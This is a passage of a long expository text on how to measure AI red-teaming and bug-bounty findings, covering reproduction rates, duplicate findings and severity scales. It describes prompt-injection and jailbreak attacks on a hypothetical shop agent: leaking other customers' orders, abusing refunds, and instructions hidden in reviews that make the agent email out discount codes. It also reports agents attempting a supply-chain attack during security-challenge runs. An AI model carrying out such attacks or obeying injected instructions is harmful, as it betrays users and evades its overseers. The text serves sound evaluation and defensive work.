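The simplest approach treats each replay as an independent trial with a fixed chance of success, like a toss of a weighted coin. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, uses this model to estimate failure rates, and finds that models with similar scores on three or fewer samples per prompt can differ substantially when sampled many more times. If the true reproduction rate is r, the chance of exactly k successes in n replays is:

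P(k successes) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

Suppose the shop accepts a report only if the attack works in at least half of the replays. The table shows the total probability of all the results that would pass.

| True reproduction rate | Passes with 10 replays (5 or more successes) | Passes with 40 replays (20 or more successes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| 30% | 15% | 0.6% |
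| 40% | 37% | 13% |
| 50% | 62% | 56% |
| 60% | 83% | 93% |
| 70% | 95% | over 99% |

If the pipeline sent the shop 100 findings that each occur 30% of the time, about 15 would pass a test of ten replays, and probably one or none would pass a test of forty. Extra replays help much less when the true rate is close to the threshold. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%, and 20 in 40 still leave a range of 34% to 66%. A report should therefore give the number of successes and replays, not only a percentage.

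The calculation also assumes that someone fixed the number of replays in advance and counted all of them. A bounty hunter whose attack works 30% of the time could run sets of ten replays until one set contained at least five successes. The chance of getting such a set within ten tries is about 80%. A pipeline that replays hundreds of attacks and reports those with the highest rates also selects for lucky results, even if nobody intended it to. In both cases, the recipient can correct for this by running a fresh set of replays after the sender has chosen the attack.

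Replaying one attack does not show how it performs in other situations. CAISI tried attacks with five malicious goals against an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average success rate was 57%. After 25 tries at each attack, 80% had succeeded at least once. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25 tries. Some attacks must therefore have had a success rate far below the average.

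### The bounty on OLMo

A state check cannot establish that a model gives bad legal advice or helps too readily with crime. Hackers and developers tested a statistical standard of proof for such failures in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, which runs the convention's AI events, offered bounties for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants prepared 200 reports in two days. Staff from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, formed a "vendor panel", which decided, as a company would, whether each report called for action.

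The organisers defined a flaw by reference to the model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and performance. A card might state that the model refuses at least 95% of a certain kind of toxic question. One bad reply would not contradict that claim. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* (2024) therefore asked for "a representative dataset", meaning a set of prompts that fairly samples some kind of use, along with the share of replies that were bad. Under AI Village's *Rubric*, the panel graded whether the report showed a violation of the model card, whether published tests already covered the behaviour, and whether the participant had collected enough prompts in a sound way.

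Many participants instead brought single prompts that had bypassed the model's safeguards once. The panel returned most submissions at the first stage of review, usually because they demonstrated a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic. After half a day of judging, the organisers changed the rules. They raised the bounty tenfold to $500 for reports that justified a change to the model card, and added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that produced a violation. They then rejudged all the existing reports and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. McGregor and colleagues recall that participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the $50 tier. By the end of the first day, the panel had stopped accepting jailbreaks for that tier, although jailbreaks submitted with systematic evidence could still earn $500.

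McGregor and colleagues do not say how many reports were accepted and rejected. Participants received $7,400 in total, enough for at most 14 of the higher $500 bounties, so no more than 7% of the 200 reports can have earned one. A simple acceptance rate would also be misleading, because the panel returned many reports with advice and participants resubmitted them.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for the best single report, was a research fellow at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In an account of the event, Shea-Blymyer describes looking for a harmful use that the model card did not mention and choosing legal advice. Shea-Blymyer first tried to get OLMo to agree with common misunderstandings of the law. These prompts worked, but someone had to read every reply closely to decide whether it was wrong.

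Shea-Blymyer then asked about laws that do not exist, including an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada, which OLMo readily summarised. Any summary of an imaginary law is false, so these answers were much easier to judge. Shea-Blymyer submitted eight such prompts with statistics for each, but the panel replied that the higher bounty required 20. After Shea-Blymyer sent 12 more, the report won, and the Allen Institute added a warning about professional advice to the model card.

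The other grand prize, for the best body of work, went to Dustin Farley. *Generative Red Team 2 Review* (2024) describes how Farley ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results, after which the panel asked for more data. Farley eventually received two $500 awards and seven $50 awards, as well as the $1,000 prize. The panel rejected one report, and time ran out on another. One of the larger awards was for a way of altering prompts that, according to the revised model card, reduced the refusal rate for malicious requests from about 90% to between 66% and 72%. This finding gave the Allen Institute a baseline against which it could measure a repair, which a single jailbreak would not provide.

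The panel had a good statistical reason to ask for different prompts instead of more runs of the same ones. Farley's 20 prompts gave 500 replies, but replies to the same prompt tend to be alike. In the extreme case, half the prompts always fail and the other half never fail. The 500 replies then contain no more information about the wider class of requests than 20 would, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 11 percentage points. With 500 different prompts, it would be about 2 points.

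The event also showed that a reproduction rate depends on the exact system. While judging, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter in a more permissive way than intended. When the filter detected a problem, it prompted OLMo to try again with an instruction to refuse, rather than blocking the reply. Many of the reports reflected this setup, and the same attacks might have had different success rates under the intended one. The organisers kept a complete log of prompts and replies, so participants could not hide failed attempts.

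The standard was demanding for people used to reporting ordinary software bugs, and meeting it took a lot of help from the panel. Other researchers have still adopted its main idea. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), propose a standard form for reporting AI flaws. For flaws in a model's outputs, they recommend stating how often relevant prompts produce the bad output.

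### OpenAI's 50% threshold

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, requires a 50% reproduction rate only for attacks that hijack someone else's agent, including those that steal data. The announcement does not specify how many replays are needed to establish that rate. Reports of other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents must show "plausible and material harm", but the announcement sets no reproduction rate for them.

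General jailbreaks are outside the programme, but OpenAI runs private bounties for particular dangers. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get answers to all five of its biological safety questions. This rule tests reliability across questions, because a prompt that worked on each question independently half the time would get all five answers in only about 3% of attempts at the full set.

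OpenAI does not explain why it chose 50%, but a high threshold saves a lot of work. Staff can usually reproduce an attack that meets it within a few tries, and they can check a repair with few tests. If an attack worked half the time before the repair, five failures in a row afterward would be good evidence of improvement, because that result would have only a 3% chance of occurring if nothing had improved. For an attack that worked 5% of the time, staff would need 59 failures in a row for similar confidence.

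The threshold is a poor measure of danger, however, because attackers can try repeatedly and against many targets. An attack with a 5% success rate has a 72% chance of working at least once in 25 independent tries. If a criminal emailed it to 1,000 people whose agents read their email, it would hijack about 50 agents. CAISI likewise warns against dismissing the risk of a large theft of user data just because attempts rarely succeed.

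Some of the most serious failures recorded so far happened in a small share of runs. CPO Magazine (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran several agents on a security challenge 122 times in total. Agents attempted harmful activity in ten of those runs, or 8%, and the most serious incident was an attempted attack on the supply chain of an open-source project. The institute discovered the activity through unusual traffic from its servers. The environment's records showed that the attempt had happened, so nobody needed to repeat it as proof. Replays would have helped estimate how often to expect another one.

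A better rule for bounties would use the same distinction. When the only evidence is a judge's or reader's opinion of a transcript, it is sensible to require a high reproduction rate, since a few odd replies might be mistakes or flukes. When logs or a state check prove that an agent sent the money, one occurrence is enough to show that the failure is possible. The reproduction rate and the severity of the harm then help to decide how urgent the repair is.

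### One failure in a million

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of a grave failure each time someone uses it, and people use it a billion times. The expected number of failures is 1,000. A team that makes 10,000 test attempts has only a 1% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance. If the team did see it, ten replays would almost certainly not reproduce it, and a 50% reproduction threshold would reject the finding.

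The same 1,000 failures could also occur because one message in a million contains an unusual phrase that makes the model fail every time. That failure is just as rare in ordinary use, but anyone who has the message can reproduce it in ten replays out of ten. A reproduction threshold therefore accepts some very rare failures and excludes others that cause the same number of incidents. The excluded failures are harder to verify by replay, and testers need a way to estimate their rate without waiting for them to occur.

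Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give a method that covers both kinds. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply when the model answers each query once. In their tests, the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

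The forecast starts from a small set of test queries, perhaps 1,000. The researchers estimate each query's elicitation probability p and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores and compare each with the share of queries that score at least as high. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that the most extreme scores will fall roughly on a straight line:

log(share of queries at or above the score) = a × score + b

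The researchers fit a and b to the ten points and extend the line. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, they find the score at which the share is one in 100,000 and convert that score back into a probability.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which a developer can calculate directly from the model. In a smaller test with sampled replies, which is closer to real use, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%, the same level as OpenAI's threshold.

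A forecast that could be wrong by a factor of ten would be too imprecise to rank two similar models. For the one-in-a-million failure, the developer could still expect between 100 and 10,000 incidents in a billion uses, which is enough to justify a repair. But a billion uses is six orders of magnitude more than 1,000 test queries, and the researchers tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They also drew their test queries and their simulated real-world queries from the same source. Attackers who adapt to the model would send different kinds of queries, so the forecast would probably be too low.

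The method also requires estimates of very small probabilities, which take many samples. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If half of the sampled replies are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimated rate is 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. They could estimate rates of about that size with 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful replies. Outside bounty hunters normally can't do this with a commercial model because they can't access its internal activity.

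Developers do have that access, and they can keep measuring after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among the queries a deployed model receives, and updating the forecast as that maximum rises. A developer could then investigate a query with an unusually high estimated chance of a harmful reply, even if all its replies so far have been harmless.

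## When are two findings the same finding?

A verified finding is still of little use to the shop if staff already know about the flaw behind it. Two of the ten findings from the shop's first run were duplicates, with the same underlying cause as a finding already reported. Grouping that run's 60 marked successes by a different rule would have produced a different number of findings and a different precision.

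### Four tests of sameness

Suppose the shop runs a longer campaign and collects 500 prompts that staff have confirmed as real successes. Three repairs would together stop all of them. Restricting the lookup tool to the logged-in customer's orders would stop 410. Requiring staff to approve refunds would stop another 75, which obtain refunds on other people's orders. Limiting the email tool to the customer's own address would stop the last 15, which hide instructions in product reviews and make the agent email discount codes to strangers.

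| Test | Two prompts are the same finding if | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | their wording is identical | 480 |
| Similar meaning | software rates their meanings as close enough | 70 |
| Same technique | they use the same trick, such as posing as staff | 6 |
| Same repair | one repair stops both | 3 |

If the pipeline sent one report for each group of similar prompts, staff would triage 70 reports to learn about three flaws. Every prompt works, but if duplicates do not count as real findings, the precision is 3/70, or about 4%.

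Counting by technique comes much closer to three, but it can count one flaw several times and miss another. Five of the six techniques work on the lookup tool, so that flaw appears five times. Two of those five can also obtain refunds. Of the 130 prompts that pose as staff, 45 get a refund, as do 30 of the 90 that invent an emergency. If the pipeline keeps one random prompt per technique, there is a 44% chance that it discards every refund prompt and the refund flaw goes unreported.

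Bug-bounty platforms generally use the repair test. Intigriti advises companies to ask whether the fix for one report would also have fixed the other. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* counts ten database-injection flaws in different parts of an application as ten findings because each needs its own fix, even though the technique is the same. The repair also has to be narrow. Switching off the shop's agent would stop all 500 prompts, but that wouldn't show that they share a cause.

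### What fuzzing researchers learned from counting crashes

A fuzzer automatically tests a program with random or slightly altered inputs. It can crash the program thousands of times through one bug, so researchers needed a quick way to count distinct bugs. AFL, a popular fuzzer, counts a crash as "unique" if the program's route through its code includes a step that no earlier crash included, or leaves out a step that every earlier crash included.

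Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, checked this rule against actual repairs. They ran AFL and a variant, AFLFast, on an old version of cxxfilt, a small programming tool, and collected 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs. They then built 812 later versions of the program and ran every input on each one to find which change stopped each crash. To avoid mistaking a crash that disappeared by luck for a repaired bug, they added tools that detect memory errors even when a program keeps running. They also read each repair to see whether it fixed more than one bug.

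All but about 100 of the inputs traced to nine bug fixes, an average of more than 6,000 "unique" crashes per bug. Part of the excess comes from pooling results across runs, because AFL applied its uniqueness rule only within each run. But the rule also distorted the comparison between the two fuzzers. AFLFast produced significantly more unique crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but its lead in actual bugs was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

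Another common method, stack hashing, groups crashes by the last few functions the program had called. Using three functions, Klees and colleagues got 595 groups for the nine bugs, far fewer than AFL's rule gave but still about 66 per bug. About 16% of the groups also mixed crashes from different bugs. One bug had caused only two crashes in all the runs, and both were in groups with crashes from other bugs, so a researcher who kept one crash per group could easily have missed that bug.

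These figures come from a single program, although Klees and colleagues cite a study that also found overcounting in other programs. Klees and colleagues recommended measuring fuzzers by the bugs they find in programs whose bugs are already known. Researchers have only partly followed this advice. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023 and found that 61% used no standard benchmark. Only six used Magma, a benchmark that puts real, previously fixed bugs back into current programs.

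Many papers instead reported how many CVEs they had obtained. A CVE is a public identifier for a vulnerability, and 59 of the papers claimed 662 of them. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339:

- maintainers had fixed or acknowledged 145 (43%);
- maintainers had ignored 69 (20%);
- 37 (11%) were invalid, for example because they were duplicates or not bugs;
- 88 (26%) were still hidden from public view.

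The share of valid CVEs is between 43% and 69%, depending on how many of the hidden ones are valid. In one case, six CVEs referred to the same bug, which the program's maintainers never acknowledged. The reviewers also reran MemLock, a fuzzer whose inventors had cited unique crashes as evidence that it was better. On three programs, MemLock again produced far more unique crashes than AFL, but it found three bugs and AFL found four.

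Some researchers replaced AFL's rule with a better but still unreliable one. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) compares the full list of functions active at each crash. Its bug table lists 264 bugs in guetzli, an image encoder, for one fuzzer and eight for another. Given what happened with cxxfilt, the 264 entries probably represent far fewer bugs. *FirmReBugger* (2026) reports that unique crashes are still a common measure for fuzzers that test the software inside devices, where small differences in timing can make one bug look like several.

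### When the repair is retraining

The repair test is clear for the lookup tool because staff can install the patch, run the 410 prompts again and see whether any still retrieves someone else's order. Some failures have no such patch. Suppose users can persuade the agent to give dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products. The developer retrains the model on examples of role-play attacks and correct refusals, which also weakens other attacks. The rates below are invented.

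| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 60% | 3% |
| Encoded request | 40% | 18% |
| Long conversation | 30% | 27% |

If an attack counts as stopped when its success rate falls below 5%, the retraining stopped only the role-play attack, and the three attacks are probably separate findings. If halving the rate is enough, the same retraining stopped both role-play and encoded requests, so they count as one finding. The order of retraining can matter too. Retraining on encoded requests first might have left role-play at 50%, and the two attacks would then have looked separate under either rule.

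Klees and colleagues used a repair to decide which crashes belonged together only if the repair was suitably minimal. A programmer can usually isolate the lines that fix one bug, but a model developer has no comparable way to find the least retraining that stops one attack. Bug bounties have a similar difficulty with web firewalls. Bugcrowd notes that some people might count a single firewall rule as one fix for many flaws. Such a rule can block many known attacks, but it leaves the faulty code in place, and a slightly different attack may still reach it.

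Testers can make the repair test more reliable by choosing the cut-off before retraining and then measuring each attack on new prompts. But distinguishing an 18% success rate from a 27% one takes about 330 attempts at each attack, and retraining a model for every pair of attacks would be far too expensive for routine scoring. Researchers therefore mostly measure how varied the prompts are.

### Diversity scores

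Self-BLEU measures how many words or short phrases each prompt shares with the others. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of attacker models that adopt different personas, uses one minus Self-BLEU on single words as its main diversity score, to match earlier work. An attacker could tell the shop's agent, "My neighbour asked me to collect her parcel, what is in it?" or "The lady next door wants this delivery picked up, please list its contents." These prompts have no words in common, so they would get the maximum score of 1, although they tell the same story and exploit the same missing check.

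Embeddings are meant to capture meaning instead of wording. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, φ, such that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two prompts by their cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = φ(a) · φ(b) / (|φ(a)| |φ(b)|)

Two findings can be compared by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their text. The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. *Auto-RT* (2025) combines the similarities between all pairs of attack strategies into one score, with lower values meaning more diversity. Other pipelines cluster the prompts and count the clusters.

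An attacker model can make its prompts less similar just by changing the subject, such as by asking about a telescope in one parcel and a wedding dress in another. "What is in order 4417?" and "Refund order 4417" would probably have similar embeddings, but the shop needs a different repair for each. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that diverse embeddings do not necessarily mean diverse attack styles or kinds of harm. The number of clusters also depends on how similar two prompts must be to share one. A stricter threshold could split the shop's 70 groups into 150 with no new attacks.

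Combining several measures does not necessarily help. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026), which describes a way to generate toxic test data, averages three measures of surface variety. One measures how much the outputs differ in length, so padding half of them with filler would raise it. Because such measures can miss differences in strategy, the method also has a language model rate strategic variety from 1 to 5, which brings back the problem of the judge's errors.

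Classifying attacks by technique can reveal repetition that varied wording hides. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort attacks into 35 known techniques. One attacker model, trained against a fixed target, wrapped the harmful request in a detailed story in 214 of 248 attacks (86%). Detecting this repetition is useful, especially when diversity is also a training reward, but the technique label does not show how many flaws the 214 attacks exposed.

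Another measure is coverage, which Wei and colleagues define as the share of their six threat categories in which at least one prompt scores above a threshold. One success in each category gives full coverage, so the other 41 of their 47 findings could have been repeats without lowering it. They separately count 12 novel attack patterns among the 47.

### Matching findings to known flaws

Testers can count distinct findings directly when they have a list of the test system's known flaws. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, describe how their security company, Ethiack, does this for AI agents that attack web applications. Experts listed 108 flaws in three deliberately vulnerable applications. A language model compares each of the agent's findings with the list and names every flaw the finding might describe. An algorithm then forms as many pairs of findings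 and flaws as possible, using each finding and each flaw at most once. If an agent reports the same leak ten times and only one flaw on the list fits, the agent gets credit once, and the protocol can count the other nine reports as duplicates.

The pairing can give vague findings too much credit. If an agent reports one leak twice, and both descriptions could fit either of two listed flaws, the algorithm credits the agent with both flaws. Conde and colleagues checked the matching on 50 findings that experts had labelled, and the model they chose got about one wrong on average. But the sample had 25 findings that each matched a different flaw, 25 false positives and no duplicates, so the check does not measure how well the method recognises duplicates.

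The list can also be incomplete, and a real but unlisted flaw counts as a false positive until an expert reviews it, so Conde and colleagues recommend regular reviews. They also merge the findings from several runs, which shows whether an agent keeps finding the same flaws. Over three runs, one agent nearly doubled its recall while remaining comparatively precise. Another agent, using the same language model, accumulated so many false positives that its combined score fell below its single-run average.

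### Duplicates in bug bounties

In a bug bounty, whether a report is a duplicate also depends on what other people have already sent. Commonly, only the first reporter gets the bounty. Salesforce, for instance, pays nothing if another researcher or its own staff found the bug earlier. Google's *Duplicates* describes a case in which two reports arrived seconds apart. In such a case, the later reporter has done the same work and is just as correct. Intigriti lets companies acknowledge this by marking a report as an "accepted duplicate".

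Payment rules can also produce duplicates. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, has seen finders share a bug with others so that several people can report it and perhaps collect more money in total.

XBOW makes an automated system that searches for web vulnerabilities. *The Road to Top 1*, published by the company, describes how the system reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, and gives the outcomes of its reports. XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The companies running the bounties had not yet decided on 158 of them, and the table shows the 886 with a listed verdict.

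| Outcome | Reports | Share of decided reports |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 15% |
| Triaged, meaning accepted but not yet resolved | 303 | 34% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 23% |
| Informative, meaning no action needed | 209 | 24% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 4% |

The precision is 49% if only resolved and triaged reports count as real, and 72% if duplicates count too. XBOW also writes that the companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which its own breakdown contradicts. The system checked its findings automatically and XBOW's security staff reviewed them before submission, but neither check could have caught a duplicate of someone else's confidential report. The breakdown does not separate those duplicates from any that repeat XBOW's own reports, although only the repeats would be a fault in the pipeline. To avoid some repeats, XBOW compared the text and screenshots of websites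 before testing and grouped likely copies of the same site, since a flaw in one copy probably exists in the others.

Duplicates become more common as more people search the same software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each report describes one of them at random. About 21% of 50 reports would be duplicates, compared with 57% of 200 reports. A fourfold increase in reports is realistic. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026, although many reports sent to bounty platforms in this period were false.

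Hunters who use the same AI models do not search at random, so their reports overlap even more. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share of submissions to its bounty program whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% the following spring. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes very detailed duplicates among the reports to curl. GamingOnLinux (2026) reported that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, complained of "enormous duplication" on the kernel's security mailing list. None of these sources gives a duplicate rate for 2026, so it is unclear how much of the extra work comes from duplicates.

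*Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, now requires people who find a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. If honest researchers can all find a flaw with the same tool, attackers probably can too. When independent researchers report the same flaw, maintainers therefore have a reason to fix it sooner, even though the second report adds no new information about the code.

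In 2026, HackerOne began giving priority in triage to researchers with a record of valid, reproducible and non-duplicate findings. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, its chief executive, Sprague (2026), argues that running one model a hundred times yields "variations of one kind", while independent people start from different ideas. Sprague has an interest in this conclusion because HackerOne's business depends on human hunters, but the duplicates reported by Linux and curl support the claim that shared tools produce similar findings.

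### The chance that the next success is new

Once a team has grouped its successes by cause, it can estimate whether further testing is likely to find anything new. Suppose the shop has 200 confirmed successes with 12 causes, and four of those causes have appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next success has a new cause ≈ causes seen once / confirmed successes = 4/200 = 2%

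To see why this works, suppose we pick one of the 200 successes at random. Its cause is missing from the other 199 only if it is one of the four that appeared once, which has a chance of 4/200. The chance that the 201st success has a new cause is almost the same. If cause i accounts for a share pᵢ of all successes, the chance that success number n has a new cause is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all causes. The expected number of causes seen exactly once among n successes is n times that sum, so dividing that number by n gives the chance.

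The 2% applies to successes, not attempts. If 4% of attempts succeed, as in the shop's first run, the team should expect to make about 1,250 more attempts before it finds a new cause. The 2% estimate is also uncertain because it is based on a count of only four, and the plausible range is about 0.5% to 5%.

The grouping has to be right as well. If ten of the 200 successes were false and each looked like a separate cause, the estimate would rise to 7%. Under the same-text test, if 460 of the 500 prompts in the earlier example had wording that appeared only once, the formula would give a 92% chance that the next prompt will have new wording. That percentage does not measure how many flaws remain.

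Another assumption is that successes are independent draws from an unchanging mix of causes. An attacker model that learns from its successes breaks this assumption, because it repeats what has worked or moves on to something else. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) tested the method on fuzzers, which adapt in a similar way. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image library and counted routes through the code the way an ecologist counts species to estimate how many a forest contains. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had taken 447 routes exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new route was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the chance was about eight in ten million.

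A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of species from the numbers seen once and twice:

estimated total = number found + [(n − 1)/n] × (number seen once)² / (2 × number seen twice)

The estimate was less stable in Böhme's example. The figures imply a total of about 6,400 routes after 12 hours but only 5,200 after 24, and after a week AFL had found 5,392, more than the second estimate. If three of the shop's 12 causes had appeared exactly twice, the formula would suggest a total of about 15, but an error of similar relative size could easily mean there were one or two more.

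Both estimates cover only the flaws that the same pipeline could find if it kept running. An attacker model that writes only in English may never find a flaw that requires a prompt in Polish, even after many successes. A 2% chance of a new cause can therefore mean either that the agent has few flaws left or that this attacker model can't find many of those that remain. Searching with a different attacker model can help show which.

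## How should severity count?

Counting successful prompts isn't enough for the shop's staff to decide whether to fix the order lookups, the refunds or the emailed discount codes first. The count doesn't determine severity, which is how much harm a flaw could do if someone exploited it or it occurred in practice.

The most obvious factor is the harm a flaw could cause. A leaked home address could put a customer in danger, while a leaked discount code costs the shop a little money. Severity also depends on how easy the flaw is to exploit. Anyone can ask the agent about an order, but to steal discount codes an attacker has to plant instructions in a review and wait for the agent to read it. A third factor is the number of people the flaw can affect, which for the lookup tool is every customer. Finally, a flaw is less severe if it gives attackers little that they couldn't get by other means.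 If the shop's public tracking page already listed the contents of each parcel, an agent that revealed the same list would add almost nothing.

### CVSS

Software security teams usually rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers a fixed set of questions. Some are about how easy the flaw is to exploit, such as whether an attacker can reach the system over a network and whether the attack requires an account. Others are about harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system and the systems connected to it. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

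The base score, the one most often published, doesn't account for how many people use the software or what an attacker could achieve without the flaw. Jailbreaks fit the scale badly. If a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, nobody's data leaks, no record changes and no service stops, so an assessor who followed the questions literally would score it 0.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *AEAS*, summarise two older criticisms of CVSS scores: different people score the same flaw differently, and the scores correlate poorly with which flaws attackers exploit. Version 4.0 of CVSS can account for whether working attack code exists, but published scores rarely include this. The existence of code is also weak evidence of danger, since only 51.4% of the more than 600 public attack programs that Shen and colleagues examined, covering 47 vulnerabilities, achieved their intended effect. Another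 system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw but does not explain its estimate.

### Scales for AI systems

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, is developing a version of CVSS for AI agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the 0.8 release to March 19, 2026, and there seems to be no version 1.0 yet. The assessor starts with the CVSS score and then rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, its tools and its memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. OWASP combines them as follows:

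agentic uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten ratings / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + agentic uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or absent protection to 0.67 for strong protection. Suppose the shop's lookup flaw has a CVSS score of 6.9 and the agent's ratings add up to 5. With a working demonstration and no protection, the uplift is 3.1 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.5, and the final score is 8.4, which moves the flaw from Medium to High.

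The formula leaves little room to distinguish flaws in a powerful agent. In two of OWASP's examples, the ratings add up to 8. At that level, if a flaw has been demonstrated and nothing protects against it, even a CVSS score of 0.1 becomes 7.8, and any score of 5.4 or higher becomes Critical. With strong protection, no score can exceed 6.7, which is in the upper part of Medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 behind this limit as provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their protections work.

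Anthropic has proposed a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the company called for a common industry framework on June 30, 2026, when it announced the return of its Fable 5 model after a suspension. The draft that Anthropic then published has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors add up points for four properties:

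- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools;
- breadth, or how many different hacking tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain it.

A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other properties. Precision affects the capability gain score. If a jailbreak produces many outputs and only some of them work, Anthropic lowers the score, since the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the good ones.

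The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same output today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Severity therefore changes over time, so a fair comparison between this year's pipeline and last year's requires rating both sets of findings as of the same date.

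Assessors may raise the calculated CJS level but not lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous by itself, such as a new critical flaw in common software, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. The rule is prudent for a developer deciding how fast to respond, but it biases pipeline scores upward because assessors can't correct ratings that are too high.

Other scales define breadth differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* counts how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, while Anthropic counts hacking tasks. A technique that unlocks every hacking task on one model would score high for breadth on Anthropic's scale and low on 0DIN's. A shared standard may still emerge. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style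 system that grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

### Why adding scores misleads

The simplest way to include severity, adding up the scores of a pipeline's findings, can rank many minor problems above a few serious ones. A pipeline with twenty findings at 3.0 would total 60 and beat one with six findings at 9.8, which would total 58.8, even though each of those six might let an attacker take over a system.

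The sum is misleading because severity scores rank flaws without measuring how much worse one is than another. A flaw scored 9.8 is worse than one scored 3.0, but not necessarily 3.3 times as bad. OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores for this reason, and the same objection applies to adding them. The table compares the sum with three alternatives and includes a third pipeline with mixed findings.

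| Rule | Twenty findings at 3.0 | Six at 9.8 | One at 9.8 and ten at 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 60 | 58.8 | 74.8 |
| Steeper weights (Low 1, Medium 4, High 16, Critical 64) | 20 | 384 | 104 |
| Number of findings at 7.0 or higher | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Single worst finding | 3.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Steeper weights fit Anthropic's description of its levels, each of which is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The exact multiplier is a matter of judgement, but any multiplier above about 1.6 per band ranks the pipeline with six Critical findings first and the one with twenty Low findings last. Steeper weights also magnify rating mistakes. If a triager wrongly rates one Low finding as Critical, it contributes 64 points, more than three times as much as all twenty Low findings together.

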